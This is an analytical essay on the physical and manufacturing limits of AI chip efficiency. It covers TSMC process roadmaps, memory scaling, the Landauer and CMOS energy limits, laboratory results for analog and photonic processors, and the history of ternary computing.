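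These forecasts are fairly safe. TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that A14 test devices had already reached close to 90% of their target performance, and that a new node now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to full production. If a planned node were in serious trouble, signs of it would probably appear years before AI chips were affected.

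A14's efficiency gain over N2P depends on which version of N2P is used for comparison. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) reports that A14 is 50% more energy-efficient than basic N2P. But N2P customers can already get a 12% improvement by mixing fast and low-power circuits on the same chip. Compared with that version, A14 uses 23% less power, which makes it 30% more efficient.

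The most favourable figure is for A12, a version of A14 for AI and other heavy computing that TSMC plans for 2029. According to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), TSMC expects A12 to be 2.3 times as efficient as N3P, which belongs to the same 3-nanometre generation as Rubin's process. If a GPU made with A12 arrives in 2030, four years after Rubin, manufacturing would have improved efficiency by about 23% a year. To keep up the 40% a year that Rahman found for leading AI chips, designers would have to add another 14% a year. They have relied heavily on using fewer bits per number, but *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that such reductions can't plausibly continue. It finds that including them nearly doubles the estimate of past progress.

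### Delayed shrinking

The basic dimensions of chips are also shrinking later than planned. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which engineers compile under the professional body IEEE, projects these dimensions about fifteen years ahead. One is the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. The roadmap once projected a half-pitch of 8 nanometres for 2028, but it now projects 8 nanometres for 2033 and 7 nanometres for 2034.

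The IRDS attributes the slower schedule partly to other methods that have made shrinking less urgent. Designers have packed circuits more tightly without narrower lines, and manufacturers have put more silicon into one package. This explanation is reasonable, but companies also look hardest for alternatives when shrinking gets expensive. An older industry roadmap ended about a decade ago, after 25 years, because it had become "too hard" (Hennessy, *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, 2026).

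A16 has also slipped, though by less. Tom's Hardware counts its move to 2027 as a delay, while TSMC says the process was ready in 2026 and that customers decide when to use it. By late November, IT之家 reported that volume production would start around the end of 2026 and that the first chips would appear about a year later.

TSMC has yet to use one major tool, high-NA lithography machines, which focus extreme ultraviolet light through wider optics to print finer lines. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel will use them for its 14A node from 2027 or 2028, while TSMC will do without them through 2029 because of their cost. According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, TSMC plans to adopt them in 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

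### Why memory shrinks more slowly than logic

SRAM, the fast memory on a processor, usually stores each bit in six transistors. Its density rose by only 6% between TSMC's N5 and N3E processes and by 11% between N3E and N2, according to *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* (Schilling, 2026). Designers have made logic denser partly by rearranging its circuits, but SRAM cells were already about as compact as manufacturers could make them. The transistors in a cell must also match closely, which is harder as they shrink because a difference of a few atoms matters more. A chip with hundreds of millions of cells fails if even a tiny fraction of them lose their bits.

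A14 should do better, with 28% more SRAM per unit area than N2P, or about 48 megabits per square millimetre. That is more than the 23% gain for logic, so overall density should rise by about 25%. TSMC's figure is only 20% because it assumes a chip with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, which handle tasks such as sending signals off the chip. If those shares refer to area, the analog part can shrink by only about 4%:

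0.5/1.23 + 0.3/1.28 + 0.2/1.04 ≈ 1/1.2

Even at A14's density, a die of 800 square millimetres, about the largest that manufacturers can print, would hold only 4.8 GB of SRAM if it contained nothing else. Storing the 14 GB of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model would take three such dies, with almost no room left for arithmetic circuits.

DRAM is much denser because each bit needs only one transistor and one capacitor, which stores charge. To read a bit, the chip connects the capacitor to a long wire and detects a small change in voltage, so the capacitor can't hold much less charge than it does today. When its footprint shrinks, manufacturers have to make it taller and thinner, which is increasingly difficult. DRAM density now doubles only about once a decade. Memory makers hope to build several layers of cells on a single die. This design, called 3D DRAM, could make density grow faster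 again, but they do not yet mass-produce it.

HBM stacks DRAM dies on top of one another. *Hurdles on the road to AGI* reports that it has 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules and uses a quarter of the power per access. The delay before the first data arrive is about the same or slightly longer. HBM therefore moves more data at once without making the memory cells smaller or faster.

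### Backside power, stacking and larger packages

On an ordinary chip, power wires and signal wires share the front of the silicon. As the wires get narrower, they get in each other's way and their resistance rises. Resistance matters because AI chips draw large currents. A 1,000-watt chip at 0.7 volts draws about 1,400 amperes, so a resistance of 35 millionths of an ohm would lose 0.05 volts, or 7% of the supply.

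A16 moves the power wires to the back of the chip and connects them directly to the transistors from below (황, 2026, *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*). The gates on the front stay nearly the same, so most of A16's gain over N2P comes from better wiring. A16 takes extra design work and mainly benefits large chips that use a lot of power, and IT之家 says only AI companies currently want it. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer, for its Feynman GPUs. Moving the wires is a one-time gain, although TSMC expects further improvements when it shrinks the back of the chip for A12.

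Packaging could bring much larger gains in peak speed. Engineers measure package size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. TSMC already makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of HBM. For 2029 it plans a system of 40 reticles. A ten-die package would have five times as many compute dies as Rubin, but it would cost more to make and to power. Peak speed per package could therefore keep growing quickly while price-performance and energy efficiency hardly change.

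The main energy savings come from shorter connections. Dies in the same package use less energy to exchange data than dies on separate circuit boards, and stacking them shortens the distance further. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit area as N2 stacks. But two stacked processors produce twice as much heat as one over the same area. Hennessy's slides list cooling first among the obstacles to dense stacking, ahead of connection density and manufacturing defects.

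### The Landauer limit

The most basic limit on efficiency comes from erasing information. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. A box divided in half by a partition, with a single gas molecule inside, shows why. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. Erasing the bit means removing the partition and pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule must be on the left, wherever it started.

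A single molecule at temperature T in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume from V₀ at constant temperature therefore takes this much work:

∫ (kT/V) dV, from V₀/2 to V₀, = kT ln 2

The molecule's own energy depends only on temperature, so it doesn't change, and all the work leaves the box as heat. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the limit is:

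1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit

An H100 uses 700 watts to perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, or about 0.7 picojoules per operation. That is 250 million times the Landauer limit, but chips could improve by much less than this gap suggests.

One operation involves far more than one bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that a very lean circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch during a typical operation. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as many transistors, so at least 480 switch.

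Each switch must also be reliable. If the energy barrier between 0 and 1 has height E, the chance that heat alone carries a bit over it is roughly e^(−E/kT). At the Landauer limit, that chance is one half. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a 1.83 GHz clock. If a tenth of the transistors switch each cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second. Keeping errors below one per second requires a barrier of at least 44 kT, or about 64 times the Landauer limit.

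A real processor also needs control circuits, which can easily multiply the number of switches by ten, and wires to carry the results. If the wires use as much energy as the transistors, total energy use doubles.

| What the comparison includes | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| One erased bit per operation | 250,000,000 |
| 480 switches per operation | 510,000 |
| Reliable switches | 8,000 |
| Control circuits | 800 |
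| Wires | 400 |

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could improve about a millionfold if they approached the Landauer limit, which is close to the figure in the second row. It estimates a gain of only about a hundredfold for the current kind of chip.

### A model of the reachable limit

That lower figure comes from the work of Ho and colleagues, who studied CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in practically all processors. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

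energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch also charges a wire of length L, with capacitance C per metre, to the supply voltage V. The model ignores leakage, which the team calculates would be negligible in an optimized chip.

Nobody knows the lowest achievable values, so the team gives each quantity a wide range. For a 4-bit operation, Q lies between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules and N between 30 and 3,000. The table shows the other ranges, with their midpoints on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows how much wire energy a chip would save by moving from today's value to the midpoint.

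| Quantity | Today | Range | Midpoint | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, picofarads per cm | 2 | 0.2–2 | 0.63 | 3.2-fold |
| Wire length, nanometres | 240 | 12.5–190 | 49 | 4.9-fold |
| Voltage, volts | 0.7 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.24 | 8.2-fold |

With every quantity at the midpoint of its range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, and a chip could perform about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and obtained a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. This is lower because a high value for either transistor or wire energy is enough to make the total energy per operation large.

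Ho and colleagues assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which puts their central estimate of the limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². Their summary of the paper gives a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times. If efficiency improves by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, it would reach the low estimate in about 2034, the central one in about 2038 and the high one in about 2043.

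This headroom depends on changes that manufacturers don't plan to make. The capacitance of wires stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022, and the 2022 IRDS expected no reduction over the following 15 years. It also projected that the distance between gates would fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and it gave a voltage of 0.6. If wire length falls in proportion to that distance, the combined saving in wire energy is:

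1 × (48/38) × (0.7/0.6)² = 1.7

The corresponding saving at the model's midpoints is about 130-fold. Most of the difference comes from voltage and wire length, and voltage is the more doubtful of the two. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry at most four times as much current when on as it leaks when off. Studies of real circuits found the lowest total energy near 0.2 volts, and other researchers argue that practical chips need at least 0.5. With a 0.5-volt minimum and the other quantities at their midpoints, the headroom shrinks from about 200-fold to about 80-fold.

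The model also underestimates the energy needed to move data, because it counts mainly the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. By the team's figures, sending one bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, nearly as much as the H100 uses for an entire 16-bit operation. Reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules. A chip could therefore have arithmetic units close to the limit and still be far less efficient overall.

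So 200-fold is best treated as a rough ceiling. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) is more pessimistic about conventional circuits, which it describes as "fast approaching practical limits". It proposes circuits that recover most of the energy they use instead of turning it into heat. Neither the Landauer limit nor the model would apply to those circuits.

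Even at the model's limit, computing would be very cheap by today's standards. A dollar of electricity would pay for about 10²² 16-bit operations. Cheaper chips would not raise that number, but for now the chip costs far more than the power. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price.

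### A forecast that GPUs would peak

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimated when GPUs will stop getting faster. It fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the growth in 32-bit speed. The model extends both trends until they reach a limit. It projects that transistors will stop shrinking at between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres, with a median date of 2030. The number of cores then keeps growing until around 2033, when each core has about as few transistors as it can work with. In this projection, performance levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

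Later chips are hard to compare with this forecast because Nvidia has used chip space for low-precision matrix units, which the model leaves out, rather than faster 32-bit arithmetic. At 32 bits, the H100 reaches 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and the newer B200 has a similar speed, so the 32-bit speed of data-centre GPUs seems to be levelling off early, below the predicted range. On the matrix units, Blackwell Ultra performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, which is already above the range.

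The dates are also doubtful, because the model uses the node's name as the size of a transistor. Epoch AI justified this by showing that the name had closely followed the smallest dimension in the past. By 2029, TSMC will have a node called A12. The model would treat it as 1.2 nanometres, close to the limit, but its gates will probably still be about 40 nanometres apart. The model also leaves out stacking. Epoch AI cites another estimate that transistor density can still increase 20- to 100-fold, depending largely on how well stacking works.

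### Failed predictions and rising research effort

Earlier forecasts of limits have often been wrong. In the early 2000s, the industry's roadmap predicted that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. The concern was reasonable, since with the leakage that Ho and colleagues cite for older transistors, the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts even when idle. Manufacturers then adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin so that the gate can surround it on three sides. With FinFETs, 80 billion transistors would waste only about 0.01 watts. In a 2014 measurement, leakage made up less than 2% of a processor's energy.

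Other predictions are harder to judge. In 2005, the computer scientist Michael Frank estimated that the technology of the time could reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt. The H100's matrix units reach about 96 billion, but they use newer technology than Frank was describing, and he gave no range of uncertainty, so it isn't clear that he was wrong.

This record is a good reason to distrust any exact date for the end of progress, but a weaker reason to expect progress to continue as before, because some warnings came true. Clock speeds stopped rising, and by some estimates transistors stopped getting cheaper. The FinFET solved the leakage problem but did not bring back the steady voltage reductions that had made each generation much more efficient.

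Avoiding the limits has also taken more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated the number of researchers working on transistor density from research spending and wages, and found that doubling the density took more than 18 times as many in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, measured as density growth divided by the number of researchers, fell by almost 7% a year, so the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace. This measure may exaggerate the decline, since some of the research improved other things, such as power consumption. But density growth has slowed since 2014, which suggests that research effort is no longer rising fast enough.

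AI spending now funds much of this effort. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, most of it in advanced processes. If AI companies cut their spending sharply, the nodes after A12 would probably arrive later.

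## Laboratory results for analog and optical processors

The limits in the previous section apply to digital circuits, in which every multiplication takes hundreds of transistor switches. An analog processor avoids most of these switches by representing numbers as physical quantities, such as voltages or the brightness of a lamp, so that a single component can multiply two numbers. Research groups have projected that such processors could be 100 times as energy-efficient as GPUs. Existing analog processors are small and at best about as energy-efficient as GPUs, and none has trained a large AI model.

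### How a circuit multiplies a matrix

Most electronic designs use a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. The devices are often resistive memory (RRAM), which stores a number as an adjustable conductance. The inputs are voltages on one set of wires. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents from all devices on the same output wire add up. The current on output wire i is therefore:

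Iᵢ = Σ (Gᵢⱼ × Vⱼ), summed over all inputs j

For example, conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens with inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts give 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 microamperes. A crossbar with 128 inputs and 128 outputs performs 16,384 such multiplications at once. The weights stay in the devices that do the arithmetic, so the technique is called analog in-memory computing. Keeping them there would help most with text generation, which memory bandwidth often limits.

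Optical processors work in a similar way. The brightness of a light source represents an input, a modulator represents the weight by the fraction of the light it lets through, and a photodetector adds up the light that reaches it. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, point out that using light also avoids the time and energy needed to charge the long wires of a large electronic crossbar. Several groups built optical neural networks in the 1990s, but progress stalled, partly because the components were large and hard to keep aligned, according to *Photonic advantage of optical encoders*.

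### The costs of noise and conversion

A digital circuit only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1, but an analog circuit working at 8 bits has to distinguish 256 levels, and random noise blurs neighbouring ones. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the random error only in proportion to the square root of their number, so halving the error to gain one bit takes four times as many measurements and about four times the energy. A digital multiplier's energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 8 bits to 9 adds only about 27%.

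Meyer and colleagues at Heidelberg University measured this trade-off on a photonic processor that fits in a standard server rack. A single pass had an average error of 19.4%, and averaging four passes reduced it to 10.9%, close to the expected halving. Further averaging helped less and less because an error of about 3%, mostly from imperfectly set weights, was the same in every pass.

Analog designs therefore gain more than digital ones from using shorter numbers. Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the energy use of an analog circuit limited by random noise 256-fold, compared with fourfold for a digital multiplier. The photonics company Lightmatter also sees 4-bit AI as an opportunity for this reason. Its chief executive, Nick Harris, writes in *A New Kind of Computer* that the energy used by photonic computing rises at least exponentially with precision.

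Systematic errors matter more as models get larger. When a matrix is too big for the chip, the chip processes it in pieces and adds the results digitally. Random errors partly cancel in the sum, but systematic errors can all have the same sign and add up. On the Heidelberg chip, which has nine inputs, a row of 4,096 weights takes 456 pieces. In the worst case, the systematic error relative to the result grows with the square root of the number of pieces, so an error of 1% becomes 21%.

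Analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) also have to turn the results back into digital form. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ADC wall", where conversion takes more energy and chip area than the analog calculation itself. Larger matrices help, because an n × n matrix involves n² multiplications but needs only about 2n converters. However, a sum of 128 products can be up to 128 times as large as a single product, so recording it in full can take seven more bits.

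Keeping the numbers analog from one layer of the network to the next avoids most conversions between analog and digital, but noise then builds up. *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence* (Zhou and Dong, 2026) describes a similar choice for optical computing, between larger optical matrix multipliers and networks that are optical from end to end.

### Peking University's equation solver

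The most widely publicized analog result came from a team led by Zhong Sun at Peking University in October 2025. The team's chip inverted matrices of the kind used in radio systems with many antennas, which is not an AI task. According to Peking University, the approach "could" offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors. The South China Morning Post adds that the speed depends on future improvements. Both figures are therefore projections, although Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* said in its headline that the chip was 1,000 times faster than high-end Nvidia GPUs.

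Inverting a matrix, or solving the equation Ax = b, usually takes a digital computer many steps. In *Solving matrix equations in one step with cross-point resistive arrays*, Sun, Pedretti and colleagues (2019) showed how a crossbar can do it in one. The crossbar's conductances represent A, and currents fed into the rows represent −b. Amplifiers adjust the column voltages until the total current into each row is zero. At that point Ax − b = 0, so the column voltages are the solution x.

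The newer result mattered mainly for its precision, which TrendForce's *Chinese Scientists Developed a Novel Chip, Crossing a Century-Old Hurdle* says rivals that of digital systems. Ulmann and colleagues, whose section on in-memory computing Sun co-wrote, explain how such solvers achieve this. One method, bit slicing, splits a number across several devices, so three 4-bit devices can store 12 bits. The added precision requires more devices, a tradeoff Yang acknowledges in USC Viterbi's *New Chip Design to Enable Arbitrarily High Precision with Analog Memories* (2024).

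The other method is iterative refinement. Suppose the circuit solves Ax = b with a 5% error. A more precise multiplication then shows how far Ax is from b, and the circuit solves for the correction, again with a 5% error. The remaining error is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. After five rounds, the error is about three parts in ten million, equivalent to about 22 bits of precision.

Refinement works because checking a solution takes only a multiplication, which is easier than solving the equation. Running a neural network is mostly multiplication, so there is no easier calculation to check the results with. The Peking result is therefore weak evidence that analog chips could run AI models at high precision. It is more relevant to training methods that need matrix inversion, which standard training does not use. Ulmann and colleagues say analog circuits have already made matrix inversion faster.

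### Microsoft's optical computer

Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, built a machine at Microsoft that deals with conversion and noise together. Its light sources and modulators multiply by the weights, and analog electronics do the remaining steps and set the brightness of the lights for the next round:

new state = α × state + β × W × tanh(state) + bias + input

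W is the matrix of weights, tanh limits large values, and α and β are constants. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds. The machine repeats the loop until the state stops changing, and only then converts it to digital form. Since every round pulls the state towards the same end point, small disturbances tend to disappear.

The prototype has 16 light sources and 16 detectors, so it holds 256 weights, each with 9 bits. It classified images of handwritten digits and clothing, and its answers matched those of a digital simulation for 99.8% of the images. For a larger test with 4,096 weights, it ran 16 small models one after another. Most of the arithmetic was still digital. In the smaller digit model, the digital layers before and after the optical part contain 12,704 weights. The optical part needs about nine rounds per image, or 2,304 multiplications, which is 15% of the total.

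Kalinin and colleagues project that a planned machine with 100 million weights would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second while drawing 800 watts. That is 500 trillion operations per second per watt at 8 bits, compared with 4.5 trillion for the latest GPUs. The prototype takes 20 nanoseconds per round and performs about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, so the planned machine would need 16 million times the prototype's throughput.

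Several parts of the design would have to improve to meet the projection. It assumes one modulator pixel per weight, while the prototype uses a patch of 120. It also assumes components that run at 2 GHz, ten times the bandwidth of the prototype's light sources, and modules that can each handle both positive and negative weights. None of these changes is obviously impossible, and Kalinin and colleagues note that all the components have established manufacturers. But the prototype's efficiency is very little evidence that the components would work together at the projected scale.

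The repeated rounds also make the comparison with GPUs less favourable. A conventional network of similar size uses each layer only once, so a GPU could run it with about a ninth of the operations. On tasks where such a network is just as accurate, the projected advantage falls from about 110-fold to 12-fold. Kalinin and colleagues expect repeated processing to be more useful for reasoning, but recognising digits and clothing is too simple a task to test this.

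### Photonic processors from companies

The companies Lightmatter and Lightelligence described their processors in *Nature* on 9 April 2025, as Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* reported. Lightmatter gave the most convincing demonstration on ordinary AI models. Its processor has four optical units that each multiply by a 128 × 128 matrix, according to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*. The processor ran ResNet, which classifies images, BERT, an early language model, and a program that plays Atari games. Lightmatter reports accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining the models.

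To get this accuracy, Lightmatter gives each block of numbers a shared scale factor, as some 4-bit digital formats do, and amplifies the result before conversion. With eightfold amplification, for example, the converter can record three more of the smallest bits, but it cuts off any sum above an eighth of the original range. This is usually a good trade because positive and negative products largely cancel, so very large sums are rare. The processor also needs control circuits to stabilize about a million temperature-sensitive optical components.

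The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second in this 16-bit format using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.82 trillion operations per second per watt. These figures are for a complete processor rather than one component, so they are much better evidence than Microsoft's projection. But an H100 from 2022 reaches 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt at its 16-bit peak. Lightmatter has shown that light can run useful models accurately, but it has not shown that using light saves energy.

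*Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* reports that Lightelligence's processor, PACE, solved Ising problems about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs. PACE takes 3 nanoseconds per matrix multiplication, with an average accuracy equivalent to 7.61 bits. Solving an Ising problem means setting many two-way switches to minimize a score based on how they interact. Noise can help by moving the system out of a poor solution, and PACE deliberately adds some. Each step also depends on the one before, which suits a processor with very short delays. Training a large language model depends much more on total throughput, so the 100-fold advantage does not apply to it.

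### Language models and training

Meyer and colleagues note that IBM has built a 64-core electronic in-memory chip that can run deep neural networks. Large language models would need far more hardware. A model with 7 billion parameters would fill more than 100,000 crossbars of 256 rows and 256 columns, before adding devices for negative weights or bit slicing. A smaller chip can load the weights a portion at a time, but rewriting resistive memory takes time and energy and gradually wears it out.

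The attention layers of a language model are also a problem for analog chips. A crossbar saves energy only if one of the matrices it multiplies stays in place for a long time, but attention multiplies matrices that the model calculates from each user's text. An analog chip would have to rewrite its devices constantly or leave attention to digital circuits.

Moving a trained model onto analog hardware can also reduce its accuracy, since no two chips have exactly the same errors and resistive devices drift over time. Ulmann and colleagues conclude that developers must train or at least fine-tune a model on the particular system that will run it. Meyer and colleagues avoided training on the chip by adding random noise during digital fine-tuning, so the model learned to tolerate errors typical of such hardware. They still had to calibrate every weight setting on their chip, so some of the work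 for each chip remained.

Training on the analog hardware itself is even harder. The standard method, backpropagation, sends error signals backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. Differences between devices distort those signals, and calculating them digitally means putting converters back between layers. One alternative, equilibrium propagation, lets the circuit settle twice, first freely and then with its outputs nudged towards the right answer. The difference between the two states at each device shows how to change its weight, so no error signal has to cross the network.

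Researchers have so far trained only small models this way or by other analog methods. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a photonic chip that learned to classify 112 × 112-pixel images, but it performs 120 billion operations per second, about 1/8,000 of an H100's 16-bit peak. More often, designers optimize an optical processor in a digital simulation, then transfer the settings to the hardware, as *Model-free optical processors using in situ reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization* explains. Such processors could reduce the cost of running models, but they still depend on digital chips for training.

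### Comparing unlike designs

A large improvement in one component can do little for the whole system. Suppose matrix arithmetic uses 60% of a system's energy. Making it completely free would leave the other 40%, so the most it could save is:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

If the analog part is 10 times as efficient, the whole system improves 2.2-fold, and if it is 100 times as efficient, 2.46-fold. In-memory computing can do better because it also avoids fetching the weights. If fetching them used another 30% of the energy, the maximum improvement for the whole system would rise to tenfold. Lightmatter itself says that moving data would limit overall efficiency even if the arithmetic needed almost no energy.

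The table compares the efficiency of whole processors, in trillions of operations per second per watt. All figures except Microsoft's come from Meyer and colleagues, and the H200 figure without sparsity is half the one they give.

| Processor | Efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg photonic processor | 0.022 | Projected power |
| Lightmatter's photonic processor | 0.82 | Reported speed and power |
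| Analog electronic accelerators | 1.74–9.34 | Varies with task and settings |
| Nvidia H200, 8 bits | 2.8, or 5.65 with sparsity | Peak speed and rated power |
| Microsoft's planned optical computer | 500 | Projected speed and power |

The Heidelberg processor does so poorly mainly because it multiplies by only a 9 × 3 matrix, and its converters and amplifiers use most of the energy. If that overhead grows only with the number of inputs and outputs, a square processor would need nearly 600 of each to match the H200 without sparsity. The largest optical crossbar that Meyer and colleagues mention is 32 × 32, and it had no electronic interface.

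Speed figures for such a small chip can also leave out the time it takes to change the weights. The Heidelberg group's network for handwritten digits has about 20,000 weights, so the chip has to load new ones more than 750 times to run the whole network. At 62 milliseconds per load, that takes about 47 seconds, which the number of operations per second doesn't include. The chip can process many images between loads, and most of the delay comes from the control electronics, so a better design could shorten it.

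The word "operation" also means different things across these designs. An operation on the Heidelberg chip can have an error of 10–20%, while one on a GPU follows exact rounding rules. A circuit that settles on the solution of an equation performs no separate operations, so to state its throughput, researchers have to count the operations a digital computer would need, which depends on the digital method they choose. A fairer test would measure the time and energy each system, including its converters and memory, needs to run the same model to the same accuracy.

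MLPerf comes close to such a test, but none of the analog or optical processors described here has a known MLPerf result. No benchmark series seems to track these designs over the years the way SPEC tracks CPUs. The Heidelberg and Microsoft groups both used the same set of handwritten digits, but classifying those digits is too easy a test to predict performance on modern AI. The Heidelberg processor classified about 98% of the digits correctly when averaging four passes, but only 72% of a sample of 400 colour photographs. Without a common benchmark series, nobody can calculate a growth rate for analog computing or estimate when it might overtake GPUs.

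Lightmatter's own business suggests this is unlikely to happen soon. The company describes its photonic processor as "a look-ahead at what may come tomorrow" and now focuses on optical connections between conventional chips.

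## Ternary processors and ternary neural networks

Nearly all digital processors are binary, so each digit is 0 or 1. A ternary (or trinary) processor uses digits with three possible values. In theory this saves about 5% of the hardware, but with real transistors the drawbacks usually outweigh this saving, and ternary processors have never become a product line. Ternary neural networks are a separate technology, despite the similar name. Their parameters take only the values −1, 0 and 1, and they run on ordinary binary chips.

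### The case for base three

A ternary digit, called a trit, can be 0, 1 or 2, or it can be −1, 0 or 1 in balanced ternary. Each place is worth three times as much as the place to its right, so in balanced ternary the number 5 is 9 − 3 − 1, written with the digits 1, −1, −1. Reversing every sign gives −5, so negative numbers need no special treatment.

A trit carries log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so 41 trits can replace 64 bits. This would cut the number of wires between circuits by 36%. Wiring takes up nearly 70% of a chip's area and accounts for over half of its switching power, according to *Efficient Ternary Logic Circuits Optimized by Ternary Arithmetic Algorithms* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

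Supporters also argue that three is the most economical base. To represent N different values in base R, a machine needs ln N ÷ ln R digits. If the hardware for one digit costs an amount proportional to R, then:

total cost = R × (ln N ÷ ln R)

N is the same for every base, so the best base is the one with the lowest R ÷ ln R. This is 2.73 for ternary and 2.89 for both binary and base four. The minimum is at R = e, or about 2.718, and *On the optimality of ternary arithmetic for compactness and hardware design* (2016) concludes that three is the best whole number because it is closest to e.

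Ternary saves 5.3% over binary, and rounding to whole digits can reduce that saving. Representing a million values takes 20 bits, at a cost of 20 × 2 = 40, or 13 trits, at a cost of 13 × 3 = 39. The argument also assumes that a three-state element costs exactly 1.5 times as much as a two-state one. If it costs more than 1.58 times as much, binary is cheaper.

### Why transistors favour base two

Etiemble (2019), in *Ternary circuits*, argues that a circuit's cost depends on the number of thresholds it must detect, which is one for binary and two for ternary. He multiplies the old formula by R − 1, which makes ternary 1.9 times as expensive as binary. This probably overstates the difference, because the new formula counts the levels twice. But if cost depends on thresholds alone, ternary is still 26% more expensive.

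Published circuit designs support him. A binary inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, has two transistors, while the ternary versions he compares have three, six and eight. The three-transistor version is just below the break-even ratio of 1.58, but it needs an extra power supply and wastes current continuously. A full adder, which adds two digits and a carry, takes 124 transistors in the ternary design and 36 in a conservative binary one. Zhao and colleagues later reduced the ternary figure to 93, which they believed was the lowest for an adder made only of ordinary transistors. Chaining these adders together gives:

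binary, 64 bits: 64 × 36 = 2,304 transistors

ternary, 41 trits: 41 × 93 = 3,813 transistors

The ternary adder is therefore 65% larger, even after the improvement.

A third level also leaves less room for noise. In a circuit that runs between 0 and 0.7 volts, neighboring levels are 0.35 volts apart in ternary and 0.7 volts apart in binary, so a disturbance half as large can turn one ternary digit into another. Doubling the supply voltage would restore the margin, but the energy lost in charging a wire grows with the square of the voltage change, so a jump of two levels loses four times as much energy as a jump of one.

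This largely defeats the purpose of having fewer wires. With random data, a binary wire changes level half of the time. A ternary wire moves by one level 4/9 of the time and by two levels 2/9 of the time. If a one-level change costs 1 unit of energy, the averages are:

binary: 1/2 × 1 = 0.5

ternary: 4/9 × 1 + 2/9 × 4 = 1.33

The 41 ternary wires would use about 1.7 times as much energy as the 64 binary wires they replace. They would still take up less space, but Etiemble points out that the space saving applies only to wires between circuits. A ternary circuit with more transistors also needs more wires inside it.

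### Setun

The best-known ternary computer is Setun, which a team under Sergei Sobolev and Nikolay Brusentsov developed at Moscow State University in 1958. According to Etiemble, the argument about the most economical base motivated the project. Setun used balanced ternary, and each 18-trit word could hold any of 387 million values, which would require 29 bits in binary. Its working memory had 81 words, equivalent to about 290 bytes. A factory in Kazan made 50 machines before production stopped in 1965.

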